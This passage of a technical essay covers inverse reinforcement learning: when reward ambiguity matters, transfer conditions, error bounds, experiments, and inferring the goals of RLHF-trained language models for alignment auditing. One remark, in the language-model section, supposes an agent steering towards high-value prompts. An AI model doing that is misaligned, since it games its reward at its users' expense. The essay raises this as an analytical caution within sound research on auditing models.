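Treating a learner as a finished expert usually makes its preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose our expert starts by pressing buttons at random and gradually reaches a probability of 0.8, averaging 0.65 over the whole record. Fitting the soft-optimal model to that average gives a room premium of 0.69 instead of 1.540. To fix this by discarding the early presses, we would need to know when the expert had stopped learning.

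## How much does the remaining ambiguity matter in use?

Ambiguity in the reward does not matter if every reward compatible with the data gives the same answer to our question. This condition always holds when we want to copy the expert. When we want to train an agent for new dynamics, whether it holds depends on what has changed, and when we want to know what the expert wants, it usually fails. More data of the same kind gives more precise answers to questions that such data can answer, but it does not resolve the remaining ambiguity.

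### Which uses need the true reward?

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* and later work by Skalse and Abate develop this idea into a general framework. A data source, such as the policy of a soft-optimal expert, divides the possible rewards into classes that each produce the same data. The intended use also divides them into classes, each containing rewards that are equally good for that use. For instance, if we only want the optimal policy in some environment, two rewards are equally good if they have the same optimal policy in that environment. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data are also equally good for the intended use.

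If a use fails this test, a better algorithm cannot fix the problem, because it works from the same data. The table shows how the test applies to the expert in the two-room example.

| What we want to know | Answer under the compatible rewards |
|---|---|
| Chance of pressing button 1, original wiring | Always 0.80 |
| What an agent without the entropy bonus would do, original wiring | Always press button 1 |
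| Chance of pressing button 1 after a fine of 1 per press | Always 0.60 |
| Chance of going to room A after the wires are swapped | Anything between 0 and 1 |
| Whether the expert likes room A | Either |

The second row holds more generally. All rewards compatible with a soft-optimal expert differ by potential shaping, which preserves the optimal policy, so we can use a randomising expert to train an agent that always takes the best action. This requires inferring a reward first. In the earlier road example, copying the soft-optimal driver's most frequent first move could put the agent on a slightly worse route, while any compatible reward would lead it to the best one. We don't need to know the temperature, since rescaling the reward leaves the best action unchanged.

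Skalse and Abate make the same distinction between purposes. They write that preferences inferred for imitation need not match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as they help the learner imitate, but that the match is crucial for understanding an agent's motives. Their analysis is mainly intended for this second purpose.

### Transfer without identifying the reward

Training an agent for a new environment falls between these two cases. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for this to work. Suppose we observe soft-optimal experts in two settings. The rewards that fit both experts can differ only by changes that don't affect the soft-optimal policy in either setting. If none of these changes affects the policy in a third setting, every reward that fits the data gives the right policy there. If any of them does, some reward fits both experts perfectly but gives the wrong policy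 in the third setting.

This is again a rank calculation. Let M₁₂ be the stacked matrix from the identification test for two experts, with 2|S| columns, and let M₁₂₃ be the corresponding matrix for all three settings. Transfer is exact if and only if

rank(M₁₂) = rank(M₁₂₃) − |S|

In other words, observing an expert in the third setting would tell us nothing new about the reward.

In the three-room example, the same ambiguity is harmless in one setting and harmful in another. The behavior of two experts with different discount factors doesn't show whether they prefer A or B, but this preference has no effect under a third discount factor either. We can therefore predict exactly how an expert with that third discount factor will behave, but the prediction fails if someone rewires button 2 to always lead to A.

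Rolland and colleagues also ask when behaviour under two discount factors is enough to predict behaviour under any other. They prove that it is enough if one action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action gives the same distribution over final states. On a grid, north then east usually leads to the same square as east then north. Walls break this rule, but the predictions still worked in their grid experiment, so the condition is stricter than necessary. Some condition is still needed, because they also found an environment with two non-commuting actions where the predictions fail.

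Their experiments include two cases where exogenous variables make full identification impossible. One is a grid with 100 squares and four wind directions, where the wind pushes the agent one extra step and changes direction at random. After they had observed experts under four different wind distributions, a fifth added no information. The recovered reward gave the optimal policy under a new distribution, although it still differed from the true reward by more than a constant.

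In the other case, the investment model, the two observed firms faced productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, and the data left hundreds of dimensions of the reward undetermined. The transfer condition nevertheless held for a third firm whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6. If we also know that the reward is a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the data from the two firms identify it exactly.

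### New dynamics, near and far

If we don't know which new environment the agent will face, we need a stronger guarantee. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that exact transfer to all dynamics near the original ones, and to every level of any safety limits, requires knowing the reward up to a constant. This holds however small the changes in dynamics are, because any neighbourhood of the original dynamics contains two sets of dynamics that together distinguish any two rewards that differ by anything other than a constant.

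But exact transfer is a demanding standard, and a small change in the dynamics may cause only a small error. Suppose our expert has the room reward but we train an agent on the button reward. The buttons then become unreliable, and each leads to the wrong room with some probability. The agent's reward doesn't depend on the room, so it keeps pressing button 1 with probability 0.80. The table shows the optimal policy under the room reward and how much total discounted reward, including the entropy bonus, the agent loses by not following it.

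| Chance that a button leads to the wrong room | Best chance of pressing button 1 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.796 | 0.0006 |
| 0.10 | 0.752 | 0.065 |
| 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.93 |
| 1 (wires swapped) | 0.200 | 8.32 |

At first, the loss grows with the square of the change: ten times as many faults cause about a hundred times the loss.

In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a bound of this kind for rewards learned from a single expert. If the reward fits the expert perfectly, the loss in a new environment is at most

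2D² sin²(θ_max) / η

Here D is the largest distance between two candidate rewards, and η depends on the entropy bonus. The angle θ_max is the largest principal angle between the reward changes that are invisible in the old environment and those that are invisible in the new one. Its sine is at most [γ/(1 − γ)]√(|S|/|A|) times the size of the change in the transition matrix. With two rooms, two buttons and a discount factor of 0.9, this multiplier is 9. It rises to 99 for a discount factor of 0.99, so the guarantee covers a much smaller range of changes when the expert is patient.

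Given the two results on angles, we want the settings of two experts to differ as much as possible, so that the reward learned from them works anywhere, but if we learn from only one expert, we want the new setting to differ as little as possible from the old one.

Experiments by Villin and colleagues show how much performance can be lost by learning a reward from a single setting. They generated sets of 10 settings, each with 20 states and 5 actions, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and measured the worst loss over 1,000 held-out settings. The settings differed from one another by similar amounts in one kind of set and by uneven amounts in the other. The table shows losses multiplied by 100.

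| Method | Evenly different settings | Unevenly different settings |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from actively chosen settings | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward learned by cycling through the settings | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned from one setting | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copy of the policy from one setting | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL in one setting | 26.6 | 96.1 |
| One policy trained to imitate experts across settings | 4.9 | 24.5 |

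A reward learned from one setting did worse than a copy of the expert's policy, even though the agent could use the reward to plan afresh in each new setting. Planning with a reward based on the wrong explanation of the expert's behaviour can be worse than not planning at all. This was a hard case because the true rewards were random and could depend on the action, and a correct assumption about the reward's structure would have helped the single-setting method. Still, the results count against the common view that a learned reward automatically transfers better than a policy.

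### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

So far the policies have been known exactly or almost exactly. With limited demonstrations, estimation errors in the reward also carry over into the new policy. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how to limit this carryover when demonstrations come from a source environment and the agent will act in a different target environment.

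The obvious method first estimates the reward from the source data, then treats this estimate as the truth and solves the target problem. The fitted values never satisfy the source equations perfectly, and the remaining error passes directly into the target reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve the source and target equations together. Eliminating the source unknowns from the joint system adds to the target equation a correction term that cancels the leading effect of this error. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities still affect both methods, and the joint method has a larger problem to solve, so it may not do better on every dataset.

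The comparison of the methods used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The target environment differed from the source in its dynamics, discount factor and temperature. The table gives results for 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and a target temperature of 0.05. The third method starts from the two-stage solution and learns a joint correction to it.

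| Average result | Two stages | Joint | Joint correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the target state values | 83.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Squared error in the reward | 5.6 | 4.8 | 18.6 |
| Loss of the new policy | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

The joint method cut the error in the state values by 92 percent but reduced the policy's loss by only about 2 percent. A policy depends on differences between actions, so large errors in state values may barely affect it. These errors matter more if a hospital wants to forecast how patients will fare. The third method's policy performed as well as the second's, although the third method's reward error was almost four times as large. Policy performance is therefore a poor measure of the reward's accuracy, even under new dynamics.

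All the methods assume that the reward for giving no treatment is known. Hao and colleagues say that their paper concerns what happens after a researcher has chosen one of the compatible rewards. If the reward assumed for no treatment is wrong, the resulting policy can therefore still be bad, however well we solve the equations.

### What more data can determine

Statistical guarantees often concern an "error" that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, so we need to check how that error is defined. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 that two errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, minus the smallest divergence that any reward in the class can achieve. The other is the squared error in the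 weights, measured in a particular way. Earlier bounds on comparable quantities shrank only in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing the bound to a tenth took a hundred times as much data instead of ten times.

The squared error in the weights is scaled in each direction by the curvature of the expert's optimal value, so errors in the undetermined directions do not count. The main theorem assumes that there are no such directions. Without that assumption, the analysis covers only the part of the weights that can be identified from behaviour.

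In the two-room example, we can learn only the sum button premium + 0.9 × room premium. The standard error of this sum is 0.025 after 10,000 presses and 0.0025 after a million, but we still learn nothing about how the sum divides between the two premiums.

If no reward in the class fits the expert's behavior, the estimate converges to the one that fits best. More data can also make us more confident in a wrong reward that fits perfectly, such as the room reward when the expert's true reward is the button reward.

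The same paper shows that if the allowed rewards are the log-probabilities of a set of candidate policies, multiplied by the temperature, then fitting the reward is the same optimisation problem as copying, meaning fitting the policy by supervised learning. With such a reward class, any advantage of inverse reinforcement learning over copying has to come from an additional assumption.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* gives an estimate that converges to the least-squares reward. It also proves that no estimator can improve on the estimate's worst-case convergence rate by more than logarithmic factors, even when the shaping term is known. The slow rate therefore comes from the difficulty of learning the policy, not from the ambiguity in the reward. Successive steps of one long record are also correlated, so the effective number of observations is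 roughly N divided by the time the expert's state takes to become nearly independent of its starting state.

### Rewards inferred from language models

The most demanding use is auditing language models to learn their goals. We can work out what a model's outputs reveal about its goals by treating the model as a soft-optimal expert. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics are deterministic because each action adds a token to the text.

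Developers who train a model on human feedback usually reward good responses and penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, the version they started from. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of response y to prompt x is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where R is the total reward of the response and λ is the weight of the penalty. Taking logs gives

R(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

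We can therefore learn how much more reward one response gets than another to the same prompt. We cannot tell how the total reward is divided among the tokens, because shaping can move reward from one token to another. We also cannot compare the rewards of responses to different prompts, because each prompt has its own unknown Z(x). Without the reference model, we cannot separate the effect of the reward from the probabilities the model started with. For example, a model might give a polite reply 80 percent of the time and a blunt one 20 percent. The reward difference between them is 1.386 if the reference model gave each reply half the time, and zero if the reference model already had the same 80/20 split.

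The unknown number for each prompt is harmless if we only want to retrain a model on the same prompts. It matters for an agent that can influence what it is asked next, because the agent can steer towards prompts with a high value.

*The Alignment Auditor* addresses non-identifiability by inferring a probability distribution over objectives, and it treats the narrowing of this distribution over successive rounds of evidence as a sign that the ambiguity is shrinking. The two-room example shows why an auditor should interpret such narrowing carefully. Suppose we first assume that the two premiums are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Even unlimited presses under the original wiring reduce the standard deviation of the room premium only from 1 to 0.74. The 95 percent range for that premium is then −0.77 to 2.15, so the forecast chance of going to room A after the swap ranges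 from 0.06 to 0.92.

The distribution narrowed because the data fixed the total and our starting assumption made extreme splits unlikely. If we had started with standard deviations of 2, the final standard deviation would have been 1.49. A better check is to find the combination of weights whose uncertainty has shrunk least. Here, the uncertainty has not shrunk at all in the direction that raises the room premium by 1 and lowers the button premium by 0.9.

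*The Alignment Auditor* and Patel and colleagues also train models on the rewards they infer. This tests whether the reward is useful, but the trivial reward λ log(π/π_ref) would pass perfectly, because the optimum of training the reference model on it with the same penalty is the original model, π. To learn about the hidden differences between prompts, an auditor would have to let the model's answers determine which prompt comes next, and even that would work only if the model plans beyond its current response.

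### What would show that a learned reward is right?

Under the original dynamics, a soft-optimal agent trained on any compatible reward, including the trivial one, behaves exactly like the expert and so earns the same score. Matching the expert's score therefore does not show that the true reward has been recovered.

A test in a changed environment is better, but only if the compatible rewards lead to different optimal policies there. They do not when Rolland and colleagues' transfer condition holds. In the windy grid, every reward that fitted the four experts was guaranteed to give the optimal policy under the new wind distribution, so success there confirmed the theory of transfer but gave no evidence about which of those rewards was true. For the same reason, AIRL's success with the disabled ant supports its reward only against alternatives that would have made the ant move differently.

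The most informative test uses a setting where the compatible rewards make very different predictions. We write down the predictions first, then observe what the expert does there. After the electrician swaps the wires, the room reward predicts that the expert will press button 1 with probability 0.2, while the button reward predicts 0.8. If either reward is true, about six presses are enough, on average, to favour it over the other by 100 to 1. Rewards with more similar predictions take more presses to tell apart. The test also requires that the expert knows about the swap and keeps the same preferences.

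In simulations we can compare the learned reward with the true one directly. Villin and colleagues do this by measuring the distance between the two after adding whichever constant brings them closest. For a person or a trained model, we have no true reward to look up, and we often can't change the environment. We can still calculate the highest and lowest values of the quantity we need across the compatible rewards. If that range is wide, a single forecast taken from it depends more on our assumptions about the expert than on the expert's behaviour.
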